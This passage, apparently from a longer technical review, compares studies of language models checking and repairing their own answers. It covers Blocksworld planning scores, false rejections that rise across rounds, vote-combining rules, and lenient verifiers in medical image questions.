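The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because GPT-4 also improved on Blocksworld. The harm in the earlier study was mainly in graph colouring, which Bohnet and colleagues didn't test. The studies did find opposite effects on Mystery Blocksworld, but 22.3% of Gemini's first plans were correct, compared with 4% of GPT-4's, and the two datasets weren't identical.

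Several results on Blocksworld with three to five blocks help separate the effects of the model, the prompt and the examples. The last two rows use checking templates from Stechly and colleagues.

| Model and setup | First plans correct | After self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Stechly and colleagues | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, prompts from Bohnet and colleagues | 42.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompts from Bohnet and colleagues | 68.0% | 89.5% |
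| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompts from Bohnet and colleagues | 49.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older templates, formal language, step-by-step reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older templates, English, no step-by-step reasoning | 18.5% | 19.2% |

A better model alone can't explain the contrast, because Gemini gained less than a point where GPT-4 had gained 15 (last row). The model also matters somewhat, since Gemini gained more than GPT-4o and Claude with the newer prompts, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve at all on Blocksworld. Nobody ran GPT-4 with the newer prompts.

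With the older templates, step-by-step reasoning alone added 9 points to Gemini's results through self-checking, the formal planning language PDDL alone added 7, and the two together added 26. This is probably because PDDL states every precondition exactly and step-by-step reasoning lets the model check each one.

Examples mattered more for writing plans than for checking them. On problems with up to seven blocks, adding eight examples to the checking prompt changed the final result by only 0.2 points. With one worked example, about 40% of Gemini's first PDDL plans were correct, and with sixteen, 49.8% were. About half of the 20-point difference between the final scores of 65.0% and 85.5% was therefore present before any checking. The rest probably came from the more detailed checking prompt, but Bohnet and colleagues changed the prompt and the planning examples together on this set.

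The repair loop did little harm because false rejections were so rare. The same method raised the Logistics score from 60.7% to 93.2%, close to the 95.0% reached with a perfect verifier. On a harder set of grid puzzles, it raised the score only from 39.7% to 43.5%, compared with 52.3% with a perfect verifier.

Changing the temperature made little difference. On Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, 79.5% of the loop's final plans were correct at temperature 0, 76.1% at 0.2 and 78.2% at 0.5, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The same temperature seems to have applied to both planning and checking, so these results don't isolate its effect on the verdicts.

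### Right answers are at greater risk in later rounds

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that models wrongly rejected correct answers more often as a loop of checking and repair continued. They tested eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters on maths, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote its reasoning in separate steps and then judged its answer. If it rejected the answer, it looked for the first wrong step, kept the steps before it and rewrote the rest.

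In later rounds, the models caught a larger share of wrong answers but also rejected a larger share of right ones. Selection may explain part of this change. A question reaches a later round only if the model has rejected every earlier answer to it, so later rounds contain a higher proportion of questions that the model judges poorly.

The researchers also asked for nine verdicts per answer and tried three rules for combining them.

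| When the loop rejects an answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is a fail | 32% | 33% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine is a fail | 5% | 69% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine are fails | 30% | 30% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine are fails | 65% | 5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns show how the whole loop affected answers that were initially right or wrong. They have different denominators, so the net effect depends on how many answers were right at the start. For the single verdict, gains and losses balance when 6.2 / (6.2 + 10.9), or 36%, of first answers are right. For the other rules, the balance point is between 27% and 37%. Voting changed how strict the verifier was, but a model that already answers half the questions correctly would still lose accuracy under all four rules.

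How the loop ended was a better indicator of harm. When the model eventually accepted an answer, only 2.5% of the initially right answers had become wrong. That share was 51.3% when the model rejected an answer but then couldn't find a faulty step, and 77.4% when it ran out of rounds.

Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the first answer in the last two situations, and the loop then fixed more answers than it broke. Wu and colleagues use a similar fallback, which also keeps the original unless there is good reason to replace it. The travel company could do the same at no extra cost by saving the first version of every trip.

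Samanta and colleagues report that the models were much better at repair when a perfect verifier identified the wrong answers, with gains of 20–40%. Accurate feedback also mattered, because restarting before the first real error was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it.

### False acceptance can lock errors in

A lenient verifier causes the opposite problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six image-reading models on questions about medical scans and slides. When the models checked proposed answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Every model was also more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for its overall leniency.

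They then ran a loop of five rounds, in which the model saw the verdict and explanation for its previous answer. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%, so the loop also made some correct answers wrong.

Jin and colleagues designed a stricter check for answers that the model had accepted. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a question about a visible detail that would distinguish them, then checks that detail in the image without seeing either answer. It keeps the first answer only if the detail supports it.

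With this check in the loop, the model accepted 42.7% of initially wrong answers at least once while they were still wrong, down from 87.7%. Final accuracy was 41.27%, almost the same as the initial accuracy. The better verifier prevented the decline, but the models could rarely produce a correct answer even when the check had flagged the old one. The check also took about nine model calls per answer, which is a lot of computation for no gain in accuracy.
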